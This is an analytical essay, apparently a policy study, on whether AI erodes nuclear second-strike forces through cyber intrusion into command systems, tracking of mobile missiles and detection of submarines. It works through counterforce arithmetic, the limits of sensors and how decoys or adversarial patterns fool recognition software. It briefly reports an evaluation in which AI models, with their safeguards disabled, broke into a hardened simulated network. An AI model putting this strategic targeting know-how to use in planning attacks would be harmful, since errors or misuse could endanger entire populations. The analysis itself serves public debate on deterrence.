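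Old equipment gave the American system some protection. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that many parts of the system used analog technology and are only now becoming digital (Hays, 2026). Hays expects the change to bring speed and resilience, but also new weaknesses to cyber attack and electronic interference. Attackers could, for example, get in through software from outside suppliers.

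AI has become very good at the first two steps. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so both models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

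The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. More importantly, the target was a simulated company, so the result does not show that any model can get into a nuclear command system, which may run on isolated networks and unusual equipment that an attacker cannot study in advance. It also does not show whether an intruder could stop a launch order.

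The news about cryptography is harder to interpret. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says that unreleased models from each company found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

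The statement does not show that any nuclear command system uses the affected algorithms. Governments have their own secret ciphers for their most sensitive traffic. An attacker who could break the cipher on a launch order would still need access to the channel. Reading an order would not let the attacker stop it, and forging one would also require valid codes.

Stopping retaliation is harder still, because a state can send the order by several routes. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent routes, the chance of blocking all five is 59 per cent. If all five use the same faulty software, the attacker might block them all by exploiting one flaw, and the chance could rise towards 90 per cent. Modernisation could therefore increase the danger if it makes separate systems more alike.

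The attacker could also never rehearse the attack, and a week before the war a routine update might remove malicious code that it had planted years earlier. That is a good reason to doubt that any government would stake its survival on such an attack. Although the defender can count enemy missiles from space, it cannot know how many undiscovered flaws its own software has. A government that reads that a $168 attack defeated a hardened network may become less confident that it could retaliate after a first strike, even if its command system is perfectly safe. If it finds an intruder during a crisis, it will have trouble telling whether the intruder came to spy or to block the order to retaliate.

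### What Moscow and Beijing object to

In a speech on 28 July 2024, Vladimir Putin likened the U.S. plan to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Germany to the arrival of the Pershings in 1983. He said the new missiles could reach Russian targets in about ten minutes and might carry nuclear warheads in future. He promised "mirror measures" and said Russia would no longer feel bound by its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Deploy Intermediate-Range Missiles in Germany*.

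Complaints have since centred on Japan. On 3 September 2026 Russia sent Tokyo a protest note about Typhon, and its foreign ministry called the deployment a threat to Russian security, as Xinhua's *Russia protests U.S. Typhon deployment in Japan* (2026) reported. The Chinese foreign ministry called Typhon "a strategic offensive weapon" that would raise the risk of military confrontation, according to Global Times' *Japan’s deployment of Typhon missile system another example of Japan’s accelerated remilitarization* (2026). The mayor of Kadena, in Okinawa, also protested because he feared that storage there would turn into a permanent deployment, as Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026) reported.

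The United States replies that these are conventional weapons for regional wars. This is convincing for Typhon, because a subsonic missile with a conventional warhead is poorly suited to a surprise attack on a government in a bunker, and the units have practised other tasks. One Typhon crew sank a target at sea with an SM-6 in Australia in July 2025, and another fired a Tomahawk at a target 600 km away in the Philippines in May 2026. Russia and China also have much larger forces of the kind they complain about, and an obvious interest in frightening Japanese voters.

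The answer is weaker for Dark Eagle. Rogoway lists command and control sites among the targets it suits, and US Strategic Command, which also runs the American nuclear forces, decides when to use it. An American general himself brought up Moscow. The United States has only a handful of the missiles, each with a tiny warhead, so they cannot decapitate Russia or China, but planners in either country would be right to think they could knock out some of its radars.

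Washington has its own reason to read these protests carefully: a state that fears for its second strike, the fear Schelling wanted to remove, would complain in much the same way as one that has merely given up a plan to invade its neighbour. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Typhon Mid-Range Capability (MRC) System* (2026) suggests that Chinese and Russian complaints about Typhon could be a sign that it is deterring them. In February 2026 the United States said it would send more launchers to the Philippines despite China's alarm (Gomez, 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*).

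A regional attack can also damage a nuclear command system without anyone intending to start a nuclear war. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised that November, allows nuclear use in response to actions against critical sites if those actions would disrupt nuclear retaliation. The Russian wording is broad enough to include a cyber attack. Russia did not respond to the strike with nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew that the drones came from Ukraine, which had no nuclear missiles to launch next. If an American Dark Eagle missile hit the same radar, they would have to consider that American nuclear missiles might follow.

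## Can AI find mobile missiles well enough to destroy them?

An attacker could also use fast image analysis to hunt the missiles themselves. Silos no longer protect missiles as they once did. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo, and by 2017 that had risen to about 90 per cent, according to the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). A missile on a truck has no silo, so its only protection is staying hidden.

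Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and faster data processing are making this kind of hiding unreliable. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) goes further, warning that states may lose the ability to guarantee a nuclear response. But Thomas MacDonald found in *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, that tracking launchers by radar from space would be very expensive and that cheap countermeasures would defeat it.

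In peacetime, most launchers sit at known bases, so an attacker doesn't need AI to find them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a scenario set in the 2030s, the blogger pimpale points out that a surprise attack could catch Russian and Chinese launchers in their garrisons. Destroying them is harder once a crisis sends them out onto the roads. The attacker then has to image the right area, spot the vehicles in it, tell launchers from trucks and decoys, follow each launcher, and land a warhead before it drives away. AI helps a great deal with recognising vehicles and matching one sighting to the next, but it cannot extend satellite coverage or shorten a missile's flight time.

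### Getting a picture

Cameras in orbit need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and better software cannot make them see through cloud. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that both conditions are met for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. They checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellite cameras could have seen all four at once for only 64 of 8,760 hours.

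Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path into a detailed image of the ground. Another mode detects moving vehicles by the small change in frequency they add to the radar's echo. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite detected cars moving as slowly as 8 km/h this way. But this mode can't detect a parked launcher, and the sharpest imaging mode covers only a small patch of ground. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argues that analysts who overlook such limits have overestimated what the sensors can do.

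Cost used to be the main obstacle. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a constellation of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. The constellation could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising this to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, each adding about $1 billion.

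Radar satellites are much cheaper now. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85 kg satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each and can show details as small as 25 cm, but each surveys only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the large radars. Matching the coverage of the 88 large satellites would therefore take about 8,800 small ones, which would cost $44 billion to $88 billion before launch, at best half as much as the large ones. A fleet of that size is no longer absurd, since SpaceX alone had more than 5,800 working communications satellites in orbit by April 2024.

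MacDonald simulated satellite constellations of different sizes, modelled how quickly the attacker would lose track of each launcher, and calculated how many warheads the attacker would need to cover the remaining uncertainty about the launchers' locations. He simulated attacks on a country with forces comparable to the attacker's and on a weaker one. Tracking the launchers required at least 50 satellites, and more under some conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. That price suggests he assumed satellites with large military radars, so cheaper satellites might reduce it.

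A defender can jam the radars or shoot the satellites down. Shooting them down works well against a handful of large satellites but poorly against thousands of small ones, because the attacker can replace small ones faster. One Falcon 9 rocket could put 60 of SpaceX's communications satellites into orbit. Adding satellites does not make jamming harder in the same way, because the jammer only has to protect the area where the launchers are.

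### Telling launchers from trucks

Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 vehicles. Recognition software flags 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It would produce about 1,100 alarms, 99 for launchers and 999 for other vehicles, so only about 9 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

The problem is the enormous number of ordinary trucks, so reducing false alarms helps far more than finding the last launcher:

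| Ordinary vehicles wrongly flagged | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 91% |

A second sensor can have much the same effect. If it has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, and it checks all the alarms from the first row, about 98 launchers and 10 other vehicles remain. Combining sensors in this way is the best case for AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* argues that no single sensor will expose launchers, but that software combining drone video, satellite images, hacked computers, phone signals and informants could greatly improve tracking.

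Combining sensors reduces false alarms only if the sensors make independent mistakes, and the defender will try to fool them all together. A good decoy has the right shape to fool a camera, the right metal to fool a radar and a transmitter that imitates a launcher crew. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly easy to deploy hundreds of false transmitters for every real one, with generative AI composing the messages. Decoys like these increase false alarms in every sensor at once.

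Disguising real launchers as civilian vehicles may work even better. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked from the outside like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even with the sharpest satellite photographs, recognition software could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads, because the images would have shown no difference. The attacker would need some other clue, such as an escort vehicle or a lorry that never visits a warehouse.

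Software can also make mistakes that a person would not. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that specially made images can fool neural networks into confident errors, and that an opponent might tamper with the data used to train them. In experiments, a printed pattern on a car's roof has hidden the car from software that searches aerial photographs. Hiding a launcher this way is more serious than making a tractor look like one, because an analyst can check the picture and reject a false alarm, but a missed launcher gives nobody a reason to look. However, paint that fools a camera does not fool radar, and the defender has to design the pattern without knowing which software the attacker uses.

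The attacker also faces uncertainty, because even a superb test record doesn't show how well its software would perform in a war. It trains the software on launchers as they appear in peacetime, and the defender can keep its best disguises in storage until a war. In a long conventional war the attacker could learn from its mistakes, but Fetter and Sankaran doubt there would be time for that before a nuclear war.

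### Keeping track between passes

An attacker who finds a mobile launcher must then keep track of it. Suppose satellites pass every ten minutes, and each time the software has a 99 per cent chance of matching the launcher to the right vehicle in the new image. The chance of getting all 144 matches in a day right is only 24 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per match, it rises to 87 per cent. AI can help by comparing each vehicle's size, speed and likely route, but it must be extremely reliable to follow one truck for a day. Shorter gaps between passes make each match easier but increase the number of matches needed.

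Satellites cannot track a launcher inside a tunnel, however often they pass overhead. North Korean missile bases almost always have underground shelters for their launchers, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS thought one base, Sinpung-dong, had room for six to nine intercontinental missiles. In a war, the launchers would leave the base, meet separate warhead units and operate from sites surveyed in advance, according to The Korea Daily's *New North Korea ICBM base discovered, nuclear threat to U.S. mainland*.

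North Korea has also built at least 21 identical drive-through buildings, each about 52 metres long, near the border with South Korea. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) describes them as probable shelters for missile or rocket trucks. If a launcher and a lorry of similar size drive into such a building and one of them comes out, satellite images may not show which one it is. Even software that had tracked the launcher without error until then would have to follow both the vehicle that left and the one still inside.

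An attacker could try to seal the tunnels instead. The National Interest's *North Korea’s Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* suggests that strikes above the entrances could trap the launchers behind rubble. The attacker would need to know every entrance and could not easily check whether the launchers had been inside.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) lists several ways to follow a launcher, besides satellites, that studies of space radar leave out. Stealthy drones can circle over an area for hours. Sensors small enough to pass for rocks can pick up the vibration and heat of a passing vehicle, and an agent might hide a tracking device on the launcher. Launchers also travel with command vehicles, fuel tankers and guards, all of which may use radios. In Iraq, the Americans built a system called Real Time Regional Gateway, which combined signals picked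 up on the ground, in the air and in space to locate a person making a phone call.

These methods work best against a weak country. American RQ-170 stealth drones flew over Iran undetected for some time, but one crashed there in December 2011. Flying enough drones over Russia or China to watch a hundred launchers would be far riskier, and if the flights were discovered in a crisis, they would look like preparation for an attack.

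### Landing a warhead in time

At 40 km/h, a launcher can get 6.7 km from its last known position in ten minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres. After 30 minutes, the radius is 20 km and the area about 1,260 square kilometres. A 100-kiloton explosion in the air might destroy an unarmoured truck within roughly 3 km. If one warhead destroys any launcher within that distance, it covers about 28 square kilometres.

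| Time since last sighting | Area | Warheads, dividing one area by the other | Warheads if the circles overlap to leave no gaps | Warheads if the launcher must stay on one straight road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 45 | about 60 | 7 |

Covering every place that 100 launchers could have reached would take 800 warheads ten minutes after the launchers were last located, and about 6,000 after thirty minutes. The United States had fewer than 2,000 long-range warheads deployed in 2025, so such an attack would be conceivable after ten minutes but impossible after thirty.

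False alarms multiply these numbers. If the attacker fired eight warheads at each of the 1,100 alarms in the first example, it would need about 8,800 and would aim roughly nine out of ten at harmless vehicles. Better recognition, with only one false alarm per 10,000 vehicles, would cut the total to fewer than 900, provided the attacker could also keep the delay to ten minutes.

That is hard to do with missiles based in the United States, which take about half an hour to arrive. Even if image analysis were instant, the launcher could be anywhere within 1,260 square kilometres by the time the missile arrived. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, by pimpale's estimate. The attacker also has to give the missile its new target. Long and Green cite a 1988 American analysis that found improved procedures could retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just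 under 12 minutes. Adding that time to a half-hour flight nearly doubles the search area.

The last column of the table shows how much mapping helps an attacker. The Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, weighed more than 100 tons with its launcher, so it could use only certain roads and would have moved slowly off them. If an attacker knows that a launcher is on a straight road through rough country, seven warheads instead of 60 are enough after half an hour. At a junction of four straight roads, the number rises to 13. Hard, open ground would favour the launcher because its crew could drive off the road.

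A warhead that could correct its aim in flight would avoid much of this problem, but only if its satellite link survived jamming and sensors tracked the target continuously until impact.

### What earlier hunts achieved

The Americans took the hunt for mobile missiles seriously well before modern AI. In July 1985, the year the SS-25 entered service, a presidential directive called for an urgent programme to attack them. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Long and Green argue that the effort achieved more than most analysts realise.

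Long and Green's evidence is suggestive but thin. Censors removed two pages about the NSA's contribution from the declassified history. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that intercepted radio signals had revealed the positions of the SS-24, a rail-based missile. The matching drone programme was so ambitious and expensive that it ended with the Cold War, before any aircraft entered service. Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have worked, and it might have fallen far short, since destroying 75 of 100 launchers would still leave 25 missiles to retaliate.

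Sceptics cite the 1991 Gulf War. American-led coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and nobody could confirm that they had destroyed a single one.

Long and Green reject the comparison with the Scud hunt. American intelligence had studied Soviet missile units for years, but it had not identified the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war. The Scud was less than half the weight of an SS-25. Coalition pilots were using conventional bombs, which must land close to the target, and they took few risks because the Scuds carried conventional warheads and mainly threatened the coalition's unity. These differences are good reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the failure to destroy the Scuds.

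Long and Green's argument about communications is less reassuring for an attacker. The Iraqis used landlines and couriers, so there was little radio traffic to intercept. Long and Green think a nuclear force could hardly operate like that, because it would be slow to receive orders and would lose contact if the landlines were destroyed. But a state willing to retaliate a day later might accept the delay, especially if it has seen units located and attacked after using their radios.

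Evidence from later wars is mixed. In 1999, Serbian air defence units survived by moving regularly. In Lebanon in 2006, Israel's air force destroyed most of Hizballah's longest-range rockets on the first day, but many smaller ones escaped. In Ukraine, American-made HIMARS rocket launchers operated from June 2022 until March 2024 before photographs or video confirmed the loss of one. Russia had drones and satellites but could not watch Ukraine's whole rear area or strike quickly enough.

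Israel did much better against Iran in June 2025. Its military said it had put about half of Iran's missile launchers out of action in twelve days. Israeli aircraft were flying freely over western Iran by then, which no attacker could expect to do over Russia or China at the start of a war. Even so, Iran was still firing missiles on the last day, and a nuclear first strike would have to destroy the launchers in far less than twelve days.

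### Who gains when both sides use AI?

How well AI can find mobile missiles depends heavily on the size and wealth of the country hiding them. Lieber and Press modelled how well various sensors could cover North Korea's roads. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but noted that Lieber and Press conceded in a footnote that it did not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and Russia about 140 times. A satellite in low orbit can survey only a limited area on each pass, and a larger country has more roads to search and more lorries that software could mistake for missile launchers.

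Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen. They argue that the strongest countries should be able to keep their forces safe, while poorer ones with small arsenals will struggle to do so. That seems right for North Korea, which has few missiles and relatively weak air defences. Their prediction is much less alarming than the claim that mobile missiles in general can no longer survive an attack.

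For the major powers, newer work tends to find that the side hiding missiles has the advantage over the side looking for them. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser 2025) introduces a set of studies on new technology and nuclear retaliation, including one on mobile missiles. Glaser writes that together they suggest American prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war are "poor and declining".

AI also helps the side hiding the missiles. A missile force can use commercial satellites to photograph its own launchers, run recognition software on the pictures and improve its camouflage until the software fails to detect them. Satellite orbits are predictable, so a computer can choose when a convoy should move. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects states to use AI to forge voices, images and intercepted messages that together give a false picture of where the missiles are. Software that combines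 data from many sensors would then be using false data designed to be consistent.

Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could still favour the attacker, who could find ways to overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent new ones. The scenario assumes that AI makes satellites and weapons far cheaper to develop and build, and that the attacker needs two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead to be ready to strike. Pimpale also accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. Digging does not require frontier AI, and a tunnel hides missiles no matter how good the attacker's algorithms are.

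A threatened state can also build more launchers. This is effective for the reason Schelling gave. An attacker that destroys 90 per cent of the launchers leaves 10 from a force of 100 but 30 from a force of 300. In 2019 American intelligence forecast that China's nuclear forces would double within a decade, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute suggested that Beijing might be reacting to AI-directed search. This is weak evidence about AI, because China had other reasons to build, including American missile defences.

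A country with mobile launchers may still feel unsafe, because it cannot see how good an opponent's recognition software is. In a 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn reported on discussions among nuclear and AI experts. Some doubted that AI could handle a task as hard as tracking launchers, and others thought the country being tracked would find ways to fool it. Geist and Lohn concluded that a rival's beliefs about AI may matter at least as much as what AI can really do.

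A government that begins to doubt its launchers would survive an attack will want to move them out of their garrisons early in a crisis. Yet Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites that cannot follow launchers on the road may still detect crews preparing to leave. An attacker who sees these preparations has a reason to strike at once, while the missiles are still at known locations. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, no country has ever dispersed its whole mobile missile force, so nobody knows how a rival watching by satellite would react.

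## Can AI make missile submarines findable?

Missile submarines are better hidden than missile launchers on lorries, because seawater blocks radar almost completely and lets light through for only a short distance. Hunters therefore rely mainly on sound, as they did in the 1960s.

### How close a hunter has to get

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It doesn't reveal the listener's position, but it gives only the direction of the sound and, at best, a rough distance. In 2021 Chinese naval researchers estimated how far away American equipment would detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250 km gap that Chinese boats use to reach the Pacific (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). A large array of microphones on the seabed would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 km and a slow one at 5 to 63 km. Missile submarines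 patrol slowly, and an array towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at only 1 to 6 km. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, presumably because neither detected the other in time.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But the submarine can detect the pulse at a much greater range than the searcher can detect the echo, so it can turn away.

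| Method | Approximate range | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | 1 to 90 km | slow, quiet boats and background noise |
| Active sonar | 3.5 to 5 km at high pitch in the Yellow Sea; perhaps 50 to 100 km at low pitch | reveals the searcher |
| Magnetic detector | about 1 km; some claim 6 km | the signal fades very fast with distance |
| Electric field detector | tens of metres | natural electrical noise |
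| Laser from above | about 200 m below the surface | cloud |
| Radar looking for wakes | from orbit, in good conditions | slow or deep boats, and wind |

A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion falls with the cube of the distance. Extending the range from 1 km to 6 km takes a detector 216 times as sensitive, and Stefanick points out that decoys would easily fool one that sensitive. Wakes look more promising because a satellite could search for them over a whole ocean. A submarine's wake can reach the surface some way behind it. However, in Chinese simulations published in 2017, the chance of seeing the wake on radar dropped sharply if the boat was slow or deep, which is how missile submarines patrol.

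An attack submarine, the type that hunts ships and other submarines, can avoid searching the ocean for a missile submarine by waiting outside an enemy port and following one out. It has to keep manoeuvring to work out the target's position from a series of directions to it, so it needs to be faster than the target and still quiet enough to avoid detection.

### The Cold War record

American attack submarines trailed Soviet missile boats, often from before they reached international waters until they returned, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Off the beach*. They had help from SOSUS, a network of seabed hydrophones near Soviet ports and in the straits beyond. Sound can travel very long distances in deep water. The US Navy once set off explosives in the North Pacific and measured the sound near New Zealand.

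Early Soviet missile submarines were noisy. Their missiles also had a short range, so submarines from the northern ports had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get near the United States. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." He thought the Navy could have seriously damaged the Soviet submarines at very short notice.

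If he was right, Soviet submarines were vulnerable for years without any help from AI. Longer-range missiles then let them stay in bastions, defended waters near home, and newer boats were quieter. China has followed a similar path. According to *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, Chinese designers probably mounted the machinery of a recent attack submarine on airbags to stop vibration reaching the hull. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress that Chinese missile boats were "not so loud" that the Navy could be sure of finding them once a crisis began. He wanted an American submarine to follow each one from the start of its patrol.

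### Where AI helps

Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI told Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that navies have good sensors but struggle to sort through more data, and messier data, than a person can manage. Neural networks are good at this because they can learn to tell a submarine's pump from a passing tanker, and they don't get tired. Charles River Analytics, an American company, built software for the US Navy that detects whether a magnetic reading contains a submarine and then classifies the type. One of its staff told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the software works in cases where older methods would fail.

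Software cannot recover a signal that noise has completely buried, and making it more sensitive also produces more false alarms. Published systems still perform worse as the signal weakens, and a navy has few recordings of an enemy's newest submarine at patrol speed to train them on. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies that people expect to expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual.

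AI can also combine data from different sensors, as it does in the hunt for mobile launchers. It can, for example, match a faint sound with a small magnetic disturbance in the same place. This works best if the software has the raw data from every sensor, which is hard to send through water. False alarms limit this method too. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that tracking software can lose its targets once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power.

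The third use is steering uncrewed vessels. European Security & Defence (2025) argues that long-endurance underwater drones have changed the old rule that a hunter must stay quiet, because a drone that gives away its position by using active sonar puts no crew at risk. Horowitz (2026), in testimony on China's undersea forces, described Chinese plans for underwater drones larger than any other country has proposed.

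### How many sensors would cover an ocean?

Suppose a sensor detects every submarine within a radius *r* and none beyond it. The circles have to overlap to leave no gaps, and in the most efficient pattern each sensor adds about 2.6*r*² of coverage, or 260 square kilometres at a radius of 10 km. Stefanick puts the Russian and Chinese patrol areas at roughly 3 million square kilometres each and the American ones at tens of millions.

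| Patrol area | Radius 5 km | Radius 10 km | Radius 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million km² (Russia or China) | 46,000 | 11,500 | 2,900 |
| 10 million km² | 154,000 | 38,500 | 9,600 |
| 30 million km² (United States) | 462,000 | 115,000 | 29,000 |

If AI doubles each sensor's detection radius from 10 to 20 km, the attacker needs only a quarter as many sensors. But this would be hard for software, because if sound spreads evenly in all directions, the signal from a submarine twice as far away is only a quarter as strong against the same noise.

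Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, has also risen recently, by about tenfold per decade, as shipping has increased. At that rate, six years of growth would cancel the fourfold improvement. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water also shortens sonar range in most areas.

False alarms add to the work. If 11,500 sensors each check for a submarine once a minute, they make about 16.6 million decisions a day. An error rate of one in a million would produce about 17 false contacts a day in an area with perhaps five real boats.

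Drones also run out of power. A Chinese naval academy calculated that a large drone with a new fuel system could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, which takes about twelve and a half days. If its station is 1,000 km from port, the round trip leaves enough fuel for only three and a half days there. Keeping one drone on station would take at least three or four drones, even with no time allowed for repairs. Seabed sensors last longer but cannot follow a submarine.

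Drones that follow a submarine in relay are also limited by how far they can signal to each other. Stefanick assumes that one drone can call the next from 10 km away, so he spaces them 10 km apart, and covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones. Better detection would not reduce this number. A call loud enough to carry 10 km would probably also warn the submarine.

The attacker could instead search with a few attack submarines. In another of Stefanick's examples, ten of them hunt five missile boats, each of which moves about a known region of 600,000 square kilometres. The chance of finding one boat is

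P = 1 − e^(−area swept / area of the region)

With a detection radius of 10 km and a speed of 10 km/h, two hunters per region have a 62 per cent chance of finding their boat in 60 days. The chance of finding all five boats is about 10 per cent. Doubling the radius raises that to 45 per cent, but the hunters also have to stay with each boat they find until they have found the rest. The example leaves out the defenders, who would be looking for the hunters the whole time. The search would also use ten of the 50 attack submarines the US Navy had in 2022, in a war where it would badly need them elsewhere.

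### Will the oceans become transparent?

People were predicting "transparent" oceans, in which submarines would be easy to find, before the current AI boom. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) reported a forecast by the former submariner Bryan Clark that new sensors and big data would make submarines much easier to detect. The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) described a study that predicted missile submarines were likely to lose their advantages over the next 30 years. David Stupples of City St George's, a London university, thinks networks of drones and sensors run by AI may make the oceans transparent by the 2030s.

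China is building such a network. Graham and Singer describe its five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*. But Erickson (2026) reports that Chinese detection is much weaker beyond the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines. So for now the network mainly threatens American attack submarines near China. It makes China's own missile submarines safer and does little to expose American ones in the open Pacific.

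In 2025 Chinese engineers described an AI system that would cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent, according to the South China Morning Post. The system uses sonar buoys dropped by helicopters, so the attacker must first know roughly where the submarine is. Even if the 5 per cent figure held everywhere, an attacker hunting ten submarines would have a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one.

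On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that combining so many sources of data was extremely hard, and that an ocean-wide network would need sensors in waters where the other side could sabotage them. He also expected countermeasures. A navy can jam signals or play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. A Russian design bureau advertises a drone that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 km, though it may not be in service.

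The other camp expects AI to speed up research and manufacturing as well as analysis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold. If each sensor cost $1 million (an invented price), that reduction would lower the cost of the 115,000 sensors for the American patrol areas from $115 billion to $11.5 billion, which a superpower could afford.

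Pimpale accepts that better sonar processing alone would not be decisive, but thinks a country with a large AI lead could combine many improved sensors to locate missile submarines within two to four years. New submarines would take at least five to seven years to design and build, so the targeted country could not replace its fleet in time. Pimpale's main doubt is whether AI can speed up factories, where much of the necessary skill is not written down.

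This argument is good on cost but weaker on countermeasures, because a navy can add decoys and jammers, or change its patrols, without building a new submarine. Pimpale also suggests that an attacker using satellite lasers could wait for a clear day. If the sky over each boat is clear half the time, independently of the others, five boats would all be under clear sky on about 3 per cent of days, and ten on about one day in a thousand. Even then, any boat deeper than the laser could reach would stay hidden. Chinese boats in the Yellow Sea, which is nowhere deeper than 140 m, could not dive out of range, though cloud often covers that sea.

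The sceptics have the better case for the American fleet, at least for the next decade. Their least certain assumption is that drones will not soon be able to trail submarines covertly for long periods. Stefanick doubts they will manage it within the next decade or two, but he finished his paper before much of the recent progress in AI. The limits he describes on detecting submarines by sound and magnetism will last longer.

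Much of the evidence is secret, including what American hydrophones can hear today. The Chinese figures for the Miyako Strait are an outsider's estimate. The Pentagon reviewed Stefanick's paper before publication, so it would presumably not reveal any secret American breakthrough. A navy that learned to track enemy submarines would have good reason to hide it, because the enemy would change its boats or their patrols if it found out. Public research can therefore support confidence in the physics, but much less confidence that nobody has found a way to track submarines despite the physical limits.

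### Large fleets and small ones

The table gives an attacker's chance of finding all the boats, assuming that it has the same chance of finding each one and that the outcomes are independent.

| Boats at sea | 50% chance of finding each | 95% chance of finding each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

If one discovery exposed a whole class of submarine, the outcomes for individual boats would not be independent, and ten boats might be little safer than one.

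The United States has 14 missile submarines and can spread them over two oceans, so it could lose one or two and still be able to retaliate on a large scale. Russia and China have fewer boats at sea and keep them in smaller areas. American forces hunting those boats would know roughly where to look, but would have to search among Russian or Chinese mines, aircraft and sensors. Both countries also have missiles on land. The danger for them is partly accidental, since an American campaign against Chinese attack submarines could sink a missile boat or convince Beijing that its missile boats were the real target.

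Britain and France each have four missile submarines and may have only one at sea. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) explains that they sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences rather than to match Russia's arsenal. That approach is safe only while the boat on patrol stays hidden. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, but Britain has no other nuclear weapons of its own, so an attacker that successfully trailed one boat from its Scottish base could eliminate Britain's whole second strike. If the attacker lost the trail, it would have to search the same area of the Atlantic however few boats Britain had at sea.

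India has only a few missile submarines and is not known to keep one at sea all the time. When all of them are in port, an attacker can find them with a satellite photograph. India also has land-based missiles and aircraft.

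## Could one strike do all of this at once?

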